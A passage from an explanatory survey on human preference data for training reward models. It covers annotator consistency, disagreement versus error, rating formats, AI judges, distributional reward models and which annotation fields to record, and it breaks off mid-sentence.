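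The four types are still useful because annotators with the same repeat rate can need different remedies. An annotator with no opinion about caveats and one who sees good arguments on both sides may each choose A over C half the time. More labels from the first would add nothing, but the second might become more consistent if told on the form whether the user wanted a short answer.

One objection is that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for varying choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating choices the same way when there is no preference behind them, or when the choices depend on something the model should not learn, such as the wording of the question.

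### Wording and the consistency of harm ratings

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts that made the same request in different words and found three pairs. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

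Both requests in one pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels. One participant gave 100 to the version about overriding boron control systems and ignoring alarms, and 0 to the version about manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, participants rated the first version 15 points higher. The researchers regard the two requests as equivalent, but some participants may have seen a real difference between them. The result shows that wording can matter a great deal, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often it does.

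The paper's best-known figure comes from a different measure. For each annotator and each type of harm, the researchers compared how much the ratings varied within that type with how much they would vary in random groups of the same person's ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within one type of harm}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the same size}}$$

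Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

This measure compares ratings of *different* prompts, so it can penalize careful reading. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a harmless question to a request for someone's medical records. One annotator rates all five 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first counts as perfectly consistent because their ratings don't vary within the topic, although only the second distinguished the harmless question from the serious request. This may also partly explain why "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings, since a person's ratings within a category can't vary much if nearly all of them are close to 100.

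The 18.6% therefore shows that the verdicts depend on whose ratings a developer keeps, but not that the remaining verdicts are more accurate. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way improves a reward model.

They also tried to predict inconsistency from annotators' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits, but these explained little or none of it. If that holds elsewhere, a developer cannot use such traits to screen out inconsistent annotators and has to test annotators' judgments for consistency instead.

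### Ratings, rankings and single scores

Asking annotators to compare two answers directly can give a different result from asking them to score each one separately. In experiments published in 1971, psychologists found that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher number on the one they rejected.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study, found a similar mismatch with language models. It collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and direct comparisons of the same answers. The scores implied a different verdict from the comparison in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and in 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

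Not every mismatch behind these rates is a contradiction, because each verdict could also be "equal". If an annotator gives two good answers a 6 and then prefers one in a direct comparison, the verdicts count as different but don't contradict each other. Annotators also perceived the answers as closer in quality in pairs where the verdicts differed than in pairs where they matched.

The format also affected evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, and used each to select the best of several answers from a language model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate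 how much the model has improved.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with two students for each pair. Each student scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers or said that neither was better.

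| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | No direct contradiction (same verdict or at least one tie) |
|---|---|---|
| One student's scores and choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two students' choices | 59% | 81% |
| Two students' scores | 54% | 86% |

Each student's verdicts in the two formats matched only about as often as two different students' choices did. But students picked opposite answers in only 12% of cases, and most of the other mismatches involved a tie in one format. This supports the idea that ties explain much of the mismatch in the earlier study.

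Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the pairs on which the two students disagreed strongly were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task and the annotators than on the answers. But the students never repeated a task in the same format, and a format study needs such repeats as a baseline. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 40% mismatch and the low overlap came from the format and how much from students who would have changed their minds anyway.

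### Evidence of more stable judgments

Human judgments of language models' answers are sometimes more stable than this. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs twice, with the left and right answers swapped the second time. This gave 24 repeats for each of three questions.

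| Question | Exactly the same rating | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Matching 16 of 24 ratings on a five-point scale is more impressive than matching 68% of choices between two answers, because fewer ratings would match by chance. No rating moved by more than one point, whereas some scores in PRISM moved across most of the scale. But the repeats came in the same session, sometimes after only a dozen other items, so participants may have remembered their ratings. Similarity is also easier to judge than preference because participants don't have to decide what matters most.

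Ratings varied more between people than when the same person repeated a rating. On overall similarity, two people's ratings were within one point of each other in 78% of cases, while the same person's repeated ratings were within one point in every case. A developer can therefore use repeats to help tell error from real differences between annotators.

Average preferences can also be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences in each. The estimates from the two halves were highly correlated, with reliability values of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones.

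Such a result is possible even if people often change their minds. If everyone picks one placement with 60% probability, they repeat their choice only 52% of the time, but 500 choices are enough to estimate the 60% to within about 4 percentage points. This is reassuring for a developer who compares a few options many times, but less so for a typical preference dataset, where most pairs have one label each and errors can average out only across similar pairs.

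### A steady misreading of the question

An annotator who misunderstands the question can still have a perfect repeat rate. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, and their choices then reflect real preferences about different things.

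If a form asks which answer is more helpful, an annotator might take "helpful" to mean "detailed". They will always choose A over C, and they may do the same with E, which copies A's wording but wrongly names Zuma. If they do, showing them both pairs ten times would give a repeat rate of 100%, and a reward model trained on their choices would prefer a detailed wrong answer to a short correct one.

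To find such misreadings, a developer can include pairs on which the intended criterion and a likely misreading favour different answers, as with C and E. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest asking annotators how they understood the question, and checking whether groups that otherwise judge alike respond differently to one item. These methods may show that the developer needs to rewrite the question, because training a separate reward model for each group would only preserve the misunderstanding.

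### Reversing the order of the answers

A preference for the first answer can also look like stability if the order stays the same. Someone who always clicks on the first answer without reading has a repeat rate of 100% when the order is unchanged and 0% when the developer reverses it. The table shows weaker preferences for the first position, measured in points of reward, when the two answers are equally good.

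| Advantage of the first position | Repeat rate, same order | Repeat rate, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 53% | 47% |
| 2 points | 79% | 21% |

When the answers are repeated in the same order, a position advantage of 2 points makes the repeat rate higher than the 74% for "much better" answers, even though the annotator has no preference between the answers themselves. Reversing the order in every repeat avoids this error, but then a low rate could come from a position effect or from ordinary instability. If a developer reverses the order in a random half of the repeats, the difference between the same-order and reversed-order rates shows the position effect.

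### The stability of AI judges

A language model used as a judge can repeat its answers almost perfectly. Developers often set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that it always picks the most probable next token, but its answers can still vary. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that two passes by the judge Kimi K3 at temperature zero agreed on 88 to 90% of items, and that a model's score could move by several points between passes.

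A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their average scores correlated only weakly with those of nine human raters, at 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the models' weak correlations.

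Repeating the same prompt mainly tests whether a judge's output is reproducible. Reversing the order of the answers is a harder test because it changes something that should not matter. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preferred answer changed. This prevents position bias from deciding the winner, but it records biased judgments and real near-ties the same way.

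Correcting for order may also do little to improve a judge's agreement with people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 matched 58.1% of participants' strong preferences when it saw the answers in one order, and 57.9% when the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders. Always choosing the answer written without personal information would have matched 55.0% of them.

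## Whether disagreement between annotators is error or difference

One annotator chooses answer A, which advises checking recent sources, and another chooses the bare answer C. Either may have clicked carelessly, or both may have chosen the answer they prefer. A developer who treats the disagreement as error will train toward a single correct label and override one of the votes, while one who treats it as difference will keep both votes as evidence of how much users vary. To choose between these treatments, the developer needs to know how much annotators disagree and why.

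### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. It can mislead when both annotators favour the same kind of answer, such as the longer one, because they will then often match by chance.

| | Second person picks longer | Second person picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person picks longer | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| First person picks shorter | 10 | 20 | 30 |
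| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. But if they chose independently at the same rates, they would still agree on $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$ of pairs. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ rises above this chance level $p_e$, as a share of the furthest it could rise:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = 0.35$$

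Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two annotators each picked the longer answer 80% of the time, 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.06.

When annotators record preference strength, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance on the scale. On a five-point scale from "first much better" to "second much better", two opposite strong preferences are four steps apart, so they count 16 times as much as a one-step mismatch between "much better" and "slightly better" for the same response.

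### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the individual judgments behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers used the differences in score to derive preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference.

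| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The share of diverging pairs does not by itself rule out error. If every pair had a right answer and each annotator independently missed it 10% of the time, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs and three would disagree on 27%. But annotators that accurate would have an unweighted kappa of about 0.64. The weighted figures are not strictly comparable with this value, but they are low enough to suggest either much more error or real differences between annotators.

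To look for causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
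| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, but their evidence does not fully support this. The "errors" in their table are flaws in the answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and no category covers careless clicks. Because two answers almost always differ in length or format, a researcher can find a plausible reason for a disagreement even when an annotator made a mistake. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

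But some of their examples are hard to explain as mistakes. One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displays a command line. Annotators could not work out which of these the user wanted by being more careful.

Ordinary training gives reward models firm preferences even on pairs where annotators disagree. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. A language-model judge showed the same pattern on MultiPref, naming a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on one, 73.8% where their preferences diverged and 42.6% where they agreed on a tie.

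### What a split vote leaves open

Suppose 100 people each judge A and C once, and the vote is 50 to 50. Half of them may always want the caveat and the other half never want it. They may all be undecided and choose differently from day to day. Or they may all consider the answers equal and pick one only because the form has no tie option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, an ICML workshop paper, that single anonymous labels cannot distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects.

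They describe each annotator's tendency on a pair by a number $m$ between −1 (always C) and +1 (always A). Three quantities then summarize the population: the average tendency $\mu$, the variance of $m$ between annotators, $\tau$, which measures lasting disagreement, and the share of judgments in which the annotator sees no winner, $\alpha$. If annotators settle such judgments with a fair coin, the share of votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. This depends only on $\mu$, and the other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

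$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

Uneven splits have the same problem. A 70 to 30 vote gives $\mu = 0.4$, which is compatible with any share of hidden ties from 0 to 60%. If there are no hidden ties, $\tau$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

Asking the same people again separates lasting differences from indecision. Record a vote for A as 1 and a vote for C as 0, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be one person's two votes. Their covariance is

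$$\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - \mathbb{E}[Y_1]\,\mathbb{E}[Y_2]$$

If annotators form two equal, fixed camps, half of them vote for A both times, so the covariance between the two votes is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If everyone flips a coin, a quarter vote for A both times, and the covariance is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. (Saravanan and colleagues record votes as +1 and −1, which makes the figures 1 and 0.) Repeated votes alone cannot distinguish coin-flipping from hidden ties, but letting annotators abstain can.

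| Population | Votes for A | Covariance of repeats | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |
| Undecided annotators | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Hidden ties | 50% | 0 | 100% |

By the same result, the rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator reverses a choice, equals twice the covariance. If different annotators disagree 40% of the time and the same annotator reverses a choice 30% of the time, lasting differences account for only 10 of the 40 percentage points. As in any repeat test, annotators who remember their first choice are less likely to reverse it, which inflates the estimate.

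Saravanan and colleagues derive a rule from these quantities. If many annotators abstain, the developer should ask for more information. If few abstain but $\tau$ is high, the model should adapt to different users. If both are low, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule only on simulated data, where 512 single labels per pair and at most 64 repeats and 64 labels with an abstain option were enough to choose the right treatment reliably. However, their formal guarantee would require about 36,000 single labels, 9,000 repeats and 570 labels with an abstain option for 95% certainty about one pair in the same setting. In practice, developers would have to pool many pairs of the same kind, such as all pairs whose responses differ in a caveat.

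A high $\tau$ also does not prove that people hold different values, because steady misreadings of the question raise it too.

### Treating disagreement as error

The error view has a well-developed method, which goes back to a paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979. It assumes that each pair has a true verdict and that annotators report it with different accuracy. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. They describe each annotator by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true verdict. An annotator who avoids committing might have this one:

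| True verdict | Says A | Says tie | Says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Tie | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C is better | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The average of the diagonal, here 0.67, is the annotator's reliability. Nobody knows the true verdicts or the matrices at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. It makes a first guess at the verdict on every pair.
2. It estimates each annotator's matrix by comparing their labels with the current verdicts.
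3. It recalculates the probability of each verdict, using the new matrices.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability of verdict $t$ is proportional to

$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that verdict is overall and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label they gave if $t$ is true. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that an annotator who is right 90% of the time votes for A, while two who are right 60% of the time vote for C. The products are $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ for C. If both verdicts are equally common, A has an 80% chance of being right, although it lost the vote.

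Huang and colleagues drop pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie. They multiply the loss of each remaining pair by a weight that rises with agreement among the reliable annotators. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref with DPO.

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Plain vote, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
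| Plain vote, with agreement weights | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred verdicts, no weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Inferred verdicts, with agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred verdicts. The formula never gives a pair a weight below 0.5. When its scaling constant is 1, a unanimous pair gets 0.88 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. With unscaled weights, which can fall to zero, the length-controlled win rate was 35.5%, no better than with the plain vote.

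The full method beat the plain vote in 32 of 36 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two models, three training methods and three scores. Fifteen of these gains were statistically significant, and ten of those were with SimPO.

Whether the method works by identifying reliable people is less certain. On MultiPref, it treats 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote, so some of the gain may come from dropping ambiguous pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its roughly 1,000 annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as coming from one person, the second from another, and so on, creating six imaginary annotators. They found systematic differences between these six, but the method also improved results there without information about who had made each judgment.

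The main objection is that "reliable" here means agreeing with a verdict inferred from everyone's votes. Suppose 30% of annotators consistently dislike caveats. On pairs like A and C, the method will probably settle on A and rate these people as inaccurate. If one annotator's matrix gives their choices an 80% chance of being wrong, their vote for C quadruples the odds in favor of A. Huang and colleagues describe the inferred verdict as a statistical summary that is not meant to force one correct answer, but a model trained on it still learns the majority's taste. The method suits pairs like A and B much better, because B wrongly names Zuma and so there is a correct answer.

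### When several answers are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that forcing people to choose one answer can create a winner where they would have accepted several. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia. Training on the majority's choice would keep only one of these answers.

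Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local and often sensitive subjects. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. Participants accepted more than one of a prompt's three answers 70% of the time. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants.

The 79% follows almost entirely from how often participants accepted answers, so it does not show that they agreed on *which* answers were acceptable. They accepted 65% of the answers, and if each acceptance had been an independent draw with that probability, at least two answers would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of shared views. On whether to insist on Malay in a private company, for instance, all three people accepted the practical answer,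 and two of them also accepted one about national identity.

An annotator can also accept two answers and still prefer one of them. The study had no forced-choice group, so we can't tell from it how these participants would have voted. It supports asking annotators whether both answers are acceptable as well as which is better, because an even split between two acceptable answers calls for a different response than a split in which each side rejects the other's choice.

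### Reward models that predict disagreement

If the differences are real, a developer can keep every vote. The simplest way is to use a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 that gives the estimated probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. If three of four annotators prefer A, the target for A is 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, a target near 0.5 can only mean a small difference in reward, so an even split between annotators with strong opposing views is treated the same as indifference among all of them.

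Zhang and colleagues therefore train a reward model to predict a normal distribution for each answer, with a mean $\mu$ (now the mean reward, not the average tendency) and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two rewards then also has a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_C \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_C,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_C^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_C\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The table shows two pairs whose answers have equal means.

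| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | C slightly better | C much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Bradley-Terry predicts 50% for both a near-tie and a pair that divides people. A predicted distribution over labels separates the two, and training fits it to the share of annotators who gave each label. A second model was trained to predict the probability of each score from 1 to 5, and an answer counts as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

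They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether these models detect diverging pairs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two diverging pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two agreed pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. The diverging pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

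| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model on each dataset beats the better Bradley-Terry model by 0.16 AUROC. Part of this gain comes from the Bradley-Terry models doing slightly worse than guessing, and the gains over guessing are about 0.12 and 0.15. A model with an AUROC of 0.62 can help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is not accurate enough to replace them.

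Another problem with predicting a variance is that pairwise choices cannot determine its scale, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows. If two answers' rewards have means that differ by 1 and standard deviations of 1, the answer with the higher mean wins 76% of the time. It wins just as often if the difference and both standard deviations are ten times as large.

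Their solution adds two coarse labels for each answer, called anchors, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the thresholds, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the probabilities of clearing them, converted to positions on the standard normal curve. The standard deviation and the mean are then

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s\,z_1$$

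With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 16% has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is about 4.

On HelpSteer3, a larger dataset, a 3-billion-parameter reward model with anchors from a DeepSeek judge reached 83.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.4% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels and 78.7% for the variance model without anchors. Predicting a variance did not help until the anchors were added. The anchors supply a strong judge's opinion of every answer, so the gain may come from that opinion rather than from the variance. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchors would test this, but the paper's four approaches did not include one. Because the anchors come from reward models or AI judges, the learned spread may also partly reflect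 how hard a judge's score is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so when annotators split into two groups, it represents their ratings as one wide spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each rating, which can produce one peak among the high ratings and another among the low ones. The method did well on reward-model benchmarks, but these only test whether it ranks answers correctly, so they don't show whether its peaks match real groups of people.

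### Matching the treatment to the cause

| Cause of the disagreement | Evidence for it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slips or missing knowledge | Annotators reverse their own choices or fail pairs with a known answer | Correct the errors |
| An unclear prompt or criterion | Annotators agree once the wording is clearer | Clarify it and collect new labels |
| Different tastes, and the model cannot tell users apart | Stable choices remain split after clarification | Model the distribution |
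| Different tastes, and the model knows something relevant about the user | The split follows the user or the user's instructions | Condition on the user |

Handling hidden ties requires a tie option and a loss that allows for ties. The other causes often occur together in one dataset, so a developer has to check each type of pair for them separately.

Comparing annotators with one another corrects errors only if most of them can get the answer right. If most annotators wrongly remember Zuma as president, both majority voting and confusion matrices will treat the well-informed minority as unreliable. Detecting this requires some pairs with independently checked answers.

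Clarifying the criterion is easy, since the form can state whether factual accuracy matters more than brevity. Clarifying the prompt is harder to justify, because real users will keep writing unclear ones. It may be better for the model to ask what the user means, but automated judges can discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear prompt and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification, so a developer who wants the model to ask has to include that preference in the judge's instructions.

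After modelling the distribution, a developer still has to decide which answer the model should give. Fang and colleagues tested choosing by a low quantile of the reward instead of its mean. At the 10% quantile, an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1.6, and one with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.1, so the second is chosen despite its lower mean. In their experiment, low quantiles selected better answers, as measured by a separate reward model. The rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that many love, and whether that is right depends on the product.

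Conditioning on the user requires data that links choices to people or to what they asked for. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that pooled votes are not enough to infer both the sizes of conflicting groups and their preferences. For example, A gets 60% of votes if 60% of users always want it and the rest never do, but also if 80% want it three quarters of the time and the rest never do. Knowing who cast each vote may not be enough if each person judges only a few pairs. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, such data cannot identify users' underlying preferences, while rankings of three or more answers can. A model that learns these preferences could give C to users who like short answers and A to those who want the caveat, but it should name Ramaphosa to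 both.

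## What to record with each comparison

A developer needs more than the label to decide whether a disagreement is an error or a difference in taste. For example, it helps to know who made each choice and whether that person would make it again. Annotation software can save most of these facts with almost no extra work, but nobody can recover them later if it doesn't. The table shows an invented record of one judgment between response A, which names Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, and response C, which only names him.

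| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | A is better |
| Preference strength | Slightly better |
| Confidence | 70% sure of making the same choice next week |
| Reason | Caution: "the office can change hands" |
| Annotator | p-0417 |
| Display order | C first, A second |
| Time taken | 38 seconds |
| Guideline version | 3 |
| Source of each answer | A: GPT-4. C: A, shortened by hand |
| Repeat | Yes, three days after the first showing, with the order reversed |

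The annotator supplies the first four entries, and the software can fill in the other six.

### What the form asks

Annotators need five verdict options: the first answer is better, the second is better, they are equal, both are bad, or the annotator cannot judge. The last three should be separate because a developer can train on an equal pair with a model that allows for ties, replace a pair of bad answers, and send a specialist any pair the annotator could not judge.

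Merging "cannot judge" with "equal" also distorts the vote. Suppose 100 people compare two proofs. Thirty prefer the first, ten prefer the second and sixty cannot follow either. The first proof gets 60% of the vote if the developer counts the sixty as ties, worth half a vote to each side, and 75% if the developer leaves them out. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add a "don't know" option, which suggests that many people guess when a form does not offer one.

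Confidence needs its own question because it is easy to confuse with preference strength. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of language models, describes a scale of "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Suppose response B names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president, and an annotator strongly prefers response A but only half remembers that Zuma resigned. The annotator can express that doubt only by choosing the lowest level, so the developer would mistake a pair with a wide quality gap for a near-tie.

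A question about confidence is most useful if the developer can check the answer. The form can ask how likely the annotator is to make the same choice next week, or what share of other annotators would agree. The two answers may differ, because someone who dislikes caveats may be certain of choosing C again while knowing that most people choose A.

Annotators can quickly record the reason for a choice by ticking criteria on a short list, such as accuracy, caution, length and format, and using a comment box for anything else. These reasons can help reveal a consistent misreading of the question that a repeat test would miss. For example, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" will repeatedly give "detail" as the reason. People sometimes invent a reason after choosing, so the developer should also compare reasons with choices. An annotator who keeps ticking "accuracy" while choosing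 long, wrong answers is probably responding to length.

### What the software saves

Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs to test whether its labels reflect real preferences: repeated items in different sessions, equivalent items in different wording, random display order, and annotator data with several items on the same criterion. They studied PRISM and PluriHarms because they could find similar prompts there that the same person had rated. In more widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

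With a pseudonymous annotator identifier and a repeat flag, researchers can measure the stability of judgements, estimate each annotator's accuracy and adapt a model to different users. Recording the display order lets them estimate how much annotators favour the first position.

Recording the guideline version helps prevent a change in the instructions from being mistaken for disagreement among annotators. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A under version 2, which asks for the more helpful answer, and 40% choose it under version 3, which asks for the shortest correct one. If each version has the same number of votes, the pooled result is 60% for A, which looks like a divided population even though the annotators were answering two different questions.

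The source field records which model or person wrote each text. Meta sampled two answers to each prompt from two different models and encouraged annotators to edit the answer they preferred (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Without a source field, a developer could not tell the model's words from the annotator's. The field also shows whether one model wins nearly all its comparisons. If it does, training may teach that model's style, as happened when Gemma's answers always won.

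The time taken is harder to interpret. In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $a$ in favour of one option. If the resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a quality gap of $g$, and the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, the average decision time is

$$T = \frac{2a^2}{g}\tanh\frac{g}{2}$$

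The mean decision time approaches $a^2$ as the gap approaches zero. On average, a choice takes 76% of that time at a gap of 2 and 48% at a gap of 4, so in this model a slow choice is evidence of a near-tie.

But the formula covers only the decision, and an annotator comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading. Two answers of 300 words each take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an annotator who gives a verdict after 15 seconds did not read them in full. A verdict after ten minutes may only mean that the annotator was interrupted. Time is therefore more useful for finding pairs that annotators did not read in full than for measuring the quality gap, unless the developer compares each person's time with their usual time for texts of the same length.

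### Four uses of a graded verdict

One use is to turn verdicts into a soft label. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each verdict a number $Z$: 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for "same", 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0 for "worse". With $\Delta$ for the reward of A minus the reward of C, their loss is

$$L = -Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

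Suppose five people judge the pair. One calls A better (1), two call it slightly better (0.75), one calls the answers the same (0.5) and one calls A slightly worse (0.25). The average is 0.65, and training settles where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.65$, which gives A a lead of 0.62. A developer with few votes can add one imaginary vote for each answer. A single vote for A then gives a soft label of 0.67 instead of 1, and five votes out of five give 0.86.

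Preference strength can also set how far the chosen answer has to lead. *Llama 2* uses the loss

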